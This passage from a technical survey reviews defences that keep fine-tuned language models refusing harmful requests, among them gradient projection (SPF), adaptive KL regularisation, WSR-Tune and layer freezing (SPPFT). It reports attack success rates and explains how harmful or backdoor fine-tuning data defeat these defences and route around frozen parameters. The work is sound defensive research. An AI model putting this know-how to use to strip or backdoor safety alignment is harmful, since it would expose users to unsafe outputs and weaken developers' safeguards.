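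With the penalty and the low-compute schedule, 40.2% of answers were unsafe, and task accuracy was almost unchanged (94.8%, compared with 95.0%). After training on the safety data alone, 34.0% of answers were unsafe, so Lisa prevented about two thirds of the increase. When the customer's data were clean, Lisa made almost no difference (34.9%, compared with 34.6%), but this task on its own barely increased the share of unsafe answers.

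Most of the protection comes from the penalty. Across data sets with 0% to 30% harmful examples, the penalty without any safety data gave an average of 32.5% unsafe answers, compared with 39.6% for the full method. But the penalty alone also cut average task accuracy from 94.8% to 87.0%, and the model learned nothing on maths because the penalty kept it close to its starting weights. In the full method, each cycle resets the point from which the penalty measures distance. This lets the model learn, but it also removes any limit on how far the weights can move over many cycles.

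### Protection that fades in longer runs

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tracked Lisa and three other defences over 20 epochs. One of the three mixes safety examples into the data. BackdoorAlign adds a secret trigger to those examples, and the provider later puts it in users' prompts to activate refusals. DeepAlign comes from the work on early tokens. The paper describes it in one place as the constrained loss and in another as training on safety examples several tokens deep.

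The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, after 5, 10 and 20 epochs. The ASR was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Defence | Harmful data: 5 | 10 | 20 | Maths: 5 | 10 | 20 | Code: 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
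| Lisa | 12.0 | 26.5 | 55.8 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 14.8 | 21.2 | 32.4 |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 | 15.4 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

ASR rose from each measurement to the next under every defence. It also rose between epochs 5 and 20 for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, although some defences had first lowered it below its original level. When Mistral was fine-tuned on maths data with Lisa, for example, its ASR fell from 23.6% to 20.2% after five epochs, then rose to 33.3% after twenty. A defence that looks adequate after a short run may therefore be inadequate for a customer who trains for longer.

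### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

The same researchers attribute the fading to how these defences balance a safety loss against a task loss. The combined gradient can still contain a component that makes refusals less likely, and this component's effect accumulates. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes that component from the task gradient.

To find it, they arranged each gradient in the shape of its weight matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the squared magnitude of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The directions from a single safety example also overlapped strongly with those from a whole batch.

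The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, one per token, so short and similar answers give a gradient concentrated in a few directions, whatever their subject. Refusals are usually short and similar, so their concentrated gradient is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. However, the method only requires that a few directions protect refusals, and it doesn't matter why there are so few.

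At each training step, SPF computes the task gradient $G^u$ from 64 of the customer's examples and the safety gradient $G^s$ from one fixed example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a two-sentence refusal. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the step should not make that refusal less likely, and SPF leaves it alone. If the inner product is negative, SPF takes the $k$ strongest output directions of $G^s$, the columns of $U_k$, and removes them from the task gradient:

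$$G=G^u-U_kU_k^\top G^u$$

For a small case, take

$$G^s=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^u=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The inner product is 2 × (−3) = −6, so the two gradients conflict. The safety gradient has one direction, the first row, and SPF sets that row of the task gradient to zero. This removes the 1 as well as the −3, although only the −3 conflicted with safety. SPF therefore prevents some harmless learning, which is why $k$ has to be small. Values of 10 to 20 worked best, while 100 or more noticeably reduced maths accuracy.

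The table gives ASR after five epochs, in percent, with ordinary fine-tuning and then with SPF.

| Model | Before | Harmful data | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 → 1.9 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 28.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 → 24.0 | 29.4 → 1.8 | 34.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 → 12.4 | 14.5 → 0.3 | 21.8 → 1.5 |

Llama's maths accuracy was 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% without it, and its code score was 98.0% with SPF and 98.3% without it. On a mixture of maths and harmful data, SPF took 1.61 GPU hours, compared with 1.26 for ordinary training. In longer runs, the attack success rate (ASR) fell towards zero instead of rising.

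Mistral ended up much safer than it started, which is surprising for a method that only removes parts of updates. The likely reason is that SPF blocks steps that would weaken refusal but keeps steps that happen to strengthen it, so the model refuses more over many steps. Some of those refusals may be needless, but the paper has no test on harmless prompts that would reveal them.

There is some independent support for the approach, since SafeGrad, which did well in the comparison by Seth and colleagues, also filters conflicting gradients.

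### Can the curvature of the loss defeat a projection?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that defences of this kind have a basic weakness, because even if fine-tuning starts at right angles to every direction that matters for safety, the curvature of the task loss bends its path into those directions.

They assume that the aligned model is already optimal for the safety behaviour in question, that the losses are smooth, and that training follows the gradient continuously. Their argument also needs three conditions. First, safety must depend strongly on a few directions in the weights and hardly at all on the rest. Second, the task gradient $g$ must start with almost no component in those sensitive directions. Third, $Hg$ must have a substantial component in them. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and $Hg$ describes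 how the gradient changes along the training path.

After a short training time $t$, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so movement along them grows with $t^2$. Near the optimum, safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$.

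Take two weights, $u$ and $s$, that both start at zero. Let the safety loss be $4s^2$ and the task loss $-u-us$. The task gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only $u$. Once $u$ has grown, increasing $s$ also lowers the task loss, so training starts to push $s$ up. After time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$, which makes the safety loss about $t^4$. It rises from 0.0001 at $t=0.1$ to 0.0016 at $t=0.2$ and 0.026 at $t=0.4$, growing about 16-fold each time the training time doubles.

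Fourth-power growth is slow at first. If the task gradient had pointed into the sensitive direction from the beginning, the loss would have grown with $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. The slow start is dangerous because someone checking the model early in training would find almost nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues' proof that their conditions make the loss of safety inevitable has a gap. It subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from growth of order $t^4$. At $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$, so the error can cancel the whole effect. For instance, the safety loss in the example can be changed to $4(s-u^2/2)^2$ without breaking any of the three conditions. The safe value of $s$ then rises as $u$ grows, and training happens to keep $s$ close to it, so the safety loss is only about $t^8/16$, or 0.00000016 at $t=0.2$. Curvature can still bend training into sensitive directions,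 but these conditions don't guarantee that safety suffers.

Their experiments don't settle this either, because they didn't measure how safety loss grows over time or test a projection. They found that safety depends on few directions, but they estimated this from 100 safe answers in a 4,096-dimensional space. Such an estimate can have at most 100 non-zero directions, so some of the concentration comes from the small sample. They also scored how far the finished update lay in the sensitive directions. This score mostly separated harmful from harmless data sets after full fine-tuning, but not clearly after LoRA.

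In the first version of the example, a projection that removes the $s$ component from every update keeps $s$ at zero and loses no safety. In the second version, the safe value of $s$ rises while the same projection holds $s$ at zero, so the safety loss becomes $4(t^2/2)^2=t^4$. A defence that recomputes the sensitive direction at every step would follow the safe values and keep the loss near zero.

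Springer and colleagues' objection applies mainly to methods that choose the sensitive directions once. They make an exception for projections that track these directions, as SPF does by computing a new safety gradient at every step. Over 20 epochs, ASR did not climb under SPF as it did under the other defences, which is consistent with this exception.

SPF also has a theorem that bounds the rise in safety loss. Ignoring noise, the bound is proportional to the learning rate times the fall in task loss. But the theorem assumes that each update is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient, whereas SPF removes only ten directions, so part of that gradient is unprotected.

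It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately. If the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection might leave a gradient of (0.8, −0.6). Rescaling could turn this into (1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along the safety direction. The evidence for SPF is therefore its measured results, which cover only refusals of harmful prompts in three models of seven to eight billion parameters.

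### Tightening the limit on risky examples

SPF decides whether to intervene by comparing gradients. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead estimate how risky the training examples are and hold the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. Their loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t=(1-\beta_t)L_{\text{task}}+\beta_t L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,r_t$$

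where $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the answers of the fine-tuned and original models, and $r_t$ is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1. If $\beta$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a maths problem with a risk of 0.05 gives $\beta=0.14$, and the model learns almost normally. A request for malware with a risk of 0.95 gives $\beta=0.86$, and the loss mostly rewards answering as the original model would.

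They tried two ways of estimating the risk. One uses a simple classifier on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answers, which takes more computation but can detect harm that depends on context.

The main test was severe, with 20 epochs of training on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 96% to 97% in five models with three to eight billion parameters. Adaptive regularisation kept the rate between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to its values before fine-tuning, while with Lisa it reached 63% to 69%. The early-token constraint did much better than Lisa, at 4.3% to 14.0%. It tied with adaptive regularisation on Llama 3.2 3B and was slightly worse on Llama 3.1 8B.

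The adaptive method had a clearer advantage against a backdoor attack, in which the attacker trains the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. When requests contained the phrase, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests after ordinary training, 21.0% with the early-token constraint and 3.7% with adaptive regularisation.

Holding the model near its original behaviour can also limit how much safer it becomes. The backdoor data included 150 ordinary refusals, which lowered Qwen2.5 7B's ASR on prompts without the trigger phrase from 17.0% to 3.3% under ordinary training, but only to 12.3% with adaptive regularisation.

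The method also depends on harmful training examples looking harmful. It worked less well on obedience examples, whose requests are innocuous. These raised Qwen2.5 7B's ASR from 3.4% to 22.8% under ordinary training and to 16.0% with the defence. A risk estimate based on the request or the answer should also be low for most harmless data, so on that data the method would behave much like ordinary fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty. Goel and colleagues intend it for harmless data as well, but there is a clearer reason to expect it to work on contaminated data.

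### Changing the coordinates

Another option is to freeze some directions in the weights. But safety may depend on a combination of many weights, in which case freezing a few of them would protect little. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) proposed WSR-Tune, which first rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates that suit the safety data.

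WSR-Tune runs harmful prompts with refusals through the model and collects the inputs $H$ that reach each matrix $W$. A singular value decomposition of $HH^\top$ gives a set of perpendicular directions $U$, ordered by how large the inputs are along each one. WSR-Tune uses these directions to rewrite $W$ as $\widetilde W=WU$. It then measures how sensitive the safety loss is to each entry of $\widetilde W$, freezes the most sensitive 10% and trains the rest. It computes $U$ once, before training.

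Suppose a module has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and every safety-related input is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). The module's response to such inputs depends on $0.6w_1+0.8w_2$, so protecting that response in the original coordinates requires freezing both weights. In the new coordinates, this combination is a single entry. WSR-Tune can freeze it and leave the other entry, $0.8w_1-0.6w_2$, free to learn the task.

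The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K. ASR is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, scored by keyword matching.

| Method | ASR (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 13.6 | 38.4 |
| RESTA | 10.6 | 36.9 |
| Lisa | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
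| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |

WSR-Tune had the lowest ASR of these methods and kept most of the maths accuracy. It lowered ASR by 13.9 points, but freezing sensitive weights in the original coordinates lowered it by 11.6 points on its own. The new coordinates lowered ASR by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. They made a much larger difference for another safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, where ASR was 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

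The gains were smaller on newer models, where ASR had less room to fall in these tests. ASR fell from 9.3% to 5.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.6% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.4% to 5.0% for Gemma 2 9B. The main comparison omits ASR before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining ASR came from fine-tuning.

The share of frozen entries made little difference. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, freezing 1% gave an ASR of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%, and freezing 20% gave 5.6%. Perhaps a very small number of entries provides most of the protection. But optimisers such as AdamW take different steps when the coordinates change, even with nothing frozen, and this alone might preserve some refusals. Training every entry in the new coordinates would distinguish the two explanations.

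## Freezing the parameters that carry safety

If refusals depend on a small part of a model, the obvious defence is to freeze that part while training the rest on the task. WSR-Tune freezes selected directions in each matrix. Other researchers have looked for individual weights or whole layers to freeze. They found it easier to locate the parts that refusals depend on than to protect the refusals, because fine-tuning can often remove them by changing other parts of the model.

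### Weights that matter for refusals and little else

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability. They used one set of harmful requests with refusals and another of ordinary Alpaca instructions with answers. For each weight and each set, they computed

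$$I(W_{ij})=\text{average of }\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

which estimates how much the loss $L$ on an answer would change if the weight were zero.

The model needs many of the weights that score highly for refusals just to read and write. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest refusal scores, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%. They therefore selected only the weights that scored highly for refusals and not for ordinary instructions. Suppose the four weights in a row have refusal scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1, and ordinary-instruction scores of 7, 1, 6 and 2. The first and second weights are the top two for refusals, but the first is also in the top two for ordinary instructions, so only the second is selected.

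The same idea works for directions in a matrix's output, which Wei and colleagues call ranks. Let $\Pi^s$ project onto the strongest output directions for refusals, and $\Pi^u$ onto the strongest ones for ordinary instructions. The part of the matrix that serves refusals alone is then

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

If the strongest refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the strongest direction for ordinary instructions is (1, 0), removing the refusal direction's component along the instruction direction leaves (0, 0.8).

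Both searches found that only a very small part of the model is used solely for refusals. Zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, while general accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks also severely weakened safety, in one case raising the ASR on plain harmful requests to 71% and leaving accuracy at 58%.

This suggests that freezing would do little to hinder fine-tuning, since 97% of the weights could still change. Wei and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning, in percent.

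| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped preserve safety after fine-tuning on ten examples, but hardly at all after 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

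Their test was unusually severe. He et al. measured an attack success rate (ASR) of only 13.0% after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples, although they used different prompts and a different judge. In the milder WSR-Tune experiments on maths, freezing a tenth of the original weights more than halved the ASR.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a newer method in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They limited the loss of safety to 1% over 1,000 training steps on several tasks by protecting the weights they judged critical. The training was meant to add abilities, so the result doesn't show that the protection would survive training on harmful examples. Ordinary training on those tasks can also cause only a small loss of safety, and without that figure for comparison, it is hard to know how much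 loss the method prevented.

The location of the critical weights varies between models. In ordinary models, Qi and colleagues found many of them in the value matrices and the middle layers' MLPs. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, they found them in the MLPs of late layers. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each kind of model.

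Freezing is also difficult because some parameters serve both safety and general ability. Wei and colleagues found more of this overlap in attention than in the MLPs, and *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety and helpfulness rely largely on the same neurons. Freezing shared weights protects refusals but limits how well the model learns the customer's task.

### A band of middle layers

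In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) froze whole layers instead. They worked with the aligned models Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini.

To find the right layers, they compared last-token hidden states for pairs of prompts. In the early layers, the angle between a harmless and a harmful prompt was about the same as between two harmless prompts. In the middle layers, the harmless–harmful angle became larger, and the gap between the two angles then levelled off. The layers where the gap grew gave a first estimate of the band.

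They refined this estimate with a scaling test much like LARF's. They multiplied all the weights in a candidate band by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming prompts the model refused. Harmful prompts would have been less useful because an aligned model refuses nearly all of them, so the count barely changes.

Llama 2 refused 169 of the 721 prompts before scaling. Multiplying layers 9 to 14 by 1.15 raised this to 237, more than with any other upper limit they tried. Extending the band down to layer 6 raised it to 297, but including layer 5 cut it to 189. They therefore chose layers 6 to 14 (counting from zero), nine of the model's 32 layers.

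Their defence, SPPFT (Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning), freezes every weight in the band and trains the other layers as usual. They tested it on three kinds of data with no harmful content: ordinary conversation, implicit-attack data and backdoor data. In the implicit-attack data, every answer began by agreeing to help. In half of the backdoor examples, the answer began the same way and the question began with a fixed phrase.

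The table shows the average rise in ASR across the four models, in percentage points. The middle column shows the results of freezing an equal share of weights, selected by Wei and colleagues' method.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Individual weights frozen | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.53 | 25.33 | 3.51 |
| Implicit attack | 58.03 | 56.25 | 2.84 |
| Backdoor | 57.74 | 56.30 | 4.23 |

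SPPFT prevented most of the damage in all three cases, while freezing individual weights prevented almost none. After training on ordinary data, Llama 2 had an ASR of 2.88% with the chosen band of layers frozen and 10.58% with nothing frozen. Freezing other layers instead was worse than freezing none, with an ASR of 13.65% for the layers above the band and 33.65% for those below it.

Full fine-tuning probably did more damage in Li and colleagues' experiments than it would with more careful settings. They used batches of four examples and learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴, at least five times the rate Seth and colleagues used with LoRA. Kim and colleagues showed that small batches and high learning rates weaken refusals. SPPFT worked despite these settings, but a customer with better ones would gain less from it.

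Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, object that freezing limits how far a model can adapt. The effect was small in the SPPFT experiments. Word overlap with the reference answers usually stayed the same or improved slightly, although for Llama 2 on ordinary data it fell from 0.270 to 0.248. The experiments mostly used general conversations, and a more specialised task might depend more on the frozen layers.

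Harmful examples in the training data weakened the protection. Li, Yao and their co-authors trained Llama 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones. With SPPFT, the ASR was 7.9% with 50 harmful examples, 25.6% with 100 and 68.3% with 200. Without SPPFT, it was 26.0%, 53.7% and 93.5%.

### Ranking prompts and classifying them

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of protecting the part of a model where refusals seem to arise. They fine-tuned six aligned models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5 to 100 harmful examples.

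They first tested whether the damaged models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. They trained the probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged one.

Two measures of a probe's performance are the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and threshold accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Threshold accuracy is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of a fixed cut-off.

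The two can differ widely, as a case with six prompts shows:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before fine-tuning | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Scores after fine-tuning | 0.45, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies all six prompts correctly before fine-tuning. Afterwards, every score is below 0.5, so the probe labels every prompt harmless and its accuracy falls to three out of six. The harmful prompt still scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.89. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 would raise accuracy to five out of six.

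The real models behaved similarly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC after harmful fine-tuning was between 0.892 and 0.997, depending on the layer and the run. Across all six models and four depths, the AUROC after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was between 0.750 and 0.995. Accuracy with the original cut-off was much worse, at 60% or less in 49 of 72 measurements. Choosing a new cut-off from harmless prompts alone often improved accuracy but sometimes reduced it, and a new cut-off would not by itself make the model refuse.

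Most of the separation comes from pretraining, so the high AUROC does not prove that what the model learned in alignment survived. Base models, which had no alignment training, separated the same prompts almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Even a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84.

Li, Yao and their co-authors concluded from their angle test that base models cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe results contradict that conclusion, but the angle measurements may still be correct. The angle test compares whole vectors with thousands of entries, so it can miss a difference confined to a few directions that a trained probe can find.

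A high probe score does not show that a part of a model produces refusals. In Llama 2 7B, probes on more than half of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring heads weakened refusals less than removing the weights identified by their own search, for the same loss of general accuracy. SWAT also selects modules by their effect on a classifier of hidden states, so its choices need testing against actual refusals.

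### The damage moves to the layers left free

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where refusals could be restored. They copied the original model's hidden state at one layer into the damaged model at every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a patch at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals to harmful prompts, while a patch at layer 15 brought the refusal rate back to between 77% and 91%. The other models showed a similar jump, each at its own depth.

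This is stronger evidence than the last-layer patch discussed earlier, because the damaged layers above this patch still had to turn the restored state into a refusal, and they did. Patching in the original model's hidden states from harmless prompts had almost no effect, so the intervention did not simply make the model refuse everything.

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to the depth where refusals came back, and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. In Llama, they froze 18 of the 32 layers. Llama had originally refused 92% to 96% of harmful prompts, but after training on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, it refused at most 1%. None of the six models refused more than 3%. Freezing SPPFT's own bands of layers did little better in the four models for which Li, Yao and their co-authors had chosen them. Those models refused 0% to 19% of harmful prompts, about the same as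 after freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

These refusal rates slightly understate how well freezing worked, because Lee and colleagues counted only refusals that used standard phrases. Many frozen models instead repeated the request and called it illegal or unethical. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no standard refusal but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Freezing reduced unsafe answers in OLMo 2 13B from around 90% to between 23% and 63%, but in Llama they remained at 89% or more.

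After the freeze, Lee and colleagues looked again for the depth where the original model's hidden states restored refusals. In Llama, it had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. In the other models, it was two to nine layers above the frozen ones. Freezing also concentrated the training in the modules that could still learn. As more of Llama was frozen, the total change to its weights fell to 0.55 times its usual size, but the average change in each of those modules rose to 1.57 times.

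Four of the models lost most of their refusals even when only one layer was trainable, while the two OLMo models kept between 66% and 96% of theirs. Losing refusals did not always make a model dangerous, since at most 3% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers were unsafe in this test.

Freezing helped much more when there were only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that Llama then refused, with the range over three runs.

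| Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower 18 layers frozen | Upper 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15 | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| 35 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

With five harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, freezing the lower layers preserved most refusals, and the model still learned most of the task. This could help a provider whose customer accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it would not stop an attacker, who can add more.

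Because every mixture had 100 examples, the experiment doesn't show whether the number of harmful examples or their share matters more. The earlier SPPFT tests suggest that the share matters, since the ASR stayed at 7.9% with 50 harmful examples among 1,050, but those tests used a different model and different settings. The distinction matters for SWAT because the 100 harmful examples in its contaminated data set make up only 0.6% of it.

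Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested a repair for models that had already been fine-tuned, which removes the two strongest directions from each LoRA update. The repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in four models after short training runs on the attention matrices. When Llama was trained for eight epochs on all seven matrices per layer, the repair restored its refusal rate to only 34%. It restored no refusals when the attacker knew about the repair.

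They also compared a version of Safe LoRA with shrinking the update by the same amount. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, Safe LoRA's projection restored refusal rates to between 80% and 96%, while shrinking restored them to between 28% and 78%, so Safe LoRA does more than undo part of the training. But it had no advantage over shrinking when the attacker had prepared for a repair.

### Insensitive modules and modules that are safe to train

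Ordinary harmful fine-tuning changed both the lower and upper layers of Llama. The fine-tuned model still refused when given the original model's hidden state at layer 15, so the changes above that layer were not enough on their own to stop refusals. But when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers, changes in the upper layers alone were enough to stop them. Layers that looked harmless in one fine-tuning run could therefore cause the damage in another.

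*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already raised this problem in research on editing facts in language models. It points out that researchers often confirm where a fact is stored by changing the model there. This test doesn't show that changing the fact requires editing that location, or that it is the best place to edit.

Finding the neurons involved in safety can still help with adding refusals. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts, then trained only those neurons to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In ten models already fine-tuned for other tasks, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 53.8% to 0.8%. But refusals are easy to retrain, as Guo and colleagues showed with ten examples, so success in training these neurons doesn't mean that freezing them would protect the model.

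Sensitivity tests are limited because each tries only a few of the changes that training could make. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same layer-scaling test as LARF, but also recorded the direction of each layer's effect. Strengthening some layers increased refusals, strengthening others reduced them, and many layers had almost no effect. *SLDR* reasonably concluded that a repair could leave out the layers with almost no effect. It would be riskier to conclude that a customer can train them freely.

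Suppose a module adds $w_1+w_2$ to the model's tendency to refuse, and its weights are 1 and −1, so it adds zero. It still adds zero if both weights are scaled by 1.2 or set to zero, so the module seems irrelevant to refusals in both a scaling test and a removal test. But if training then moves the second weight to −2, the module adds −1, and the model is less likely to refuse.

A module that is not sensitive to scaling or removal may still be unsafe to train. Those tests can suggest that training it is safe, but confirming this requires training the module and measuring refusals afterwards. The result may depend on the data, the length of training and which other modules are free to change.

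## Finding modules that can change without disturbing safety features

SWAT trains some attention modules before the rest, so it first has to find modules that can change without much effect on safety. In *Towards Secure Tuning*, an earlier version of the SWAT paper, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) damaged modules and measured the effect with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless instructions by the model's hidden states. They found that counting refusals doesn't work because damaged models often produce gibberish or blank answers.

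### Paired instructions and a linear classifier

Du and colleagues took 200 harmful instructions from AdvBench and replaced as few words as possible to make each one harmless. For example, a request for a script that can "exploit vulnerabilities" in software became a request for one that can "enhance security measures". The two versions have nearly the same length and grammar, so a classifier cannot use those to tell them apart. They trained the classifier on 100 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The test set has 200 instructions, so each one accounts for half a percentage point of accuracy.

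They represent an instruction by $h$, the hidden state of its last token in the last layer. The classifier is

$$C(h)=\sigma\big(W_2(W_1h+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the cut-off between the two labels. For Llama 2 7B, $W_1$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $W_2$ reduces the result to one number. Although this looks like a network with two layers, there is no nonlinear function between them, so they combine into one:

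$$W_2(W_1h+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)\,h+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

The score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of $h$ plus a constant. With that many weights, a classifier can fit almost any labelling of 200 training instructions, so only its accuracy on the test pairs is very informative. Test accuracy was 99.0% for Llama 2 7B, 99.5% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for Qwen2 7B.

Du and colleagues' pairs control for phrasing but not for trigger words, since each harmful version contains the words that make it harmful. The classifier may therefore mainly recognise vocabulary. According to *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers of this kind rely on both trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. With Dolly as the harmless training data, their accuracy on AdvBench fell from 100% to 27.5% when the researchers removed the harmful content from the prompts.

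In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the classifiers clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat word matching. They lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Du and colleagues don't compare their classifier with one that uses only the words, so it is unclear how much of the 99% depends on vocabulary.

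### Drift after fine-tuning

To see whether fine-tuning changes these features, Du and colleagues trained one classifier on the original model's hidden states and another on the fine-tuned model's. They then tested each classifier on both models. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the original classifier's accuracy on a model fine-tuned with SWAT.

| Model | Original classifier, original model | Original classifier, fine-tuned model | New classifier, fine-tuned model | New classifier, original model | Original classifier, SWAT model |
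|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.5 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 91.0 | 99.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |

Du and colleagues call this change "security feature drift". Harmful and harmless instructions remain almost perfectly separable after fine-tuning, but the original boundary no longer separates them as well.

Llama 3's features seem to have moved less than the fall to 89.5% implies. The new classifier is 99.5% accurate on the fine-tuned model and 97.0% accurate on the original, so one boundary works well for both. The original classifier happened to learn a boundary that worked less well on the fine-tuned model. The same is largely true of Qwen2. Llama 2 is the only model for which both classifiers did badly on the version they were not trained on.

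The size of the drift also doesn't closely match the loss of refusals. The original classifier's accuracy fell almost twice as far for Llama 2 as for Llama 3, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 55 points for Llama 2 and 66 for Llama 3. Three models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction. In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues describe drift as only one reason for the loss of safety.

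### Zeroing half of a module

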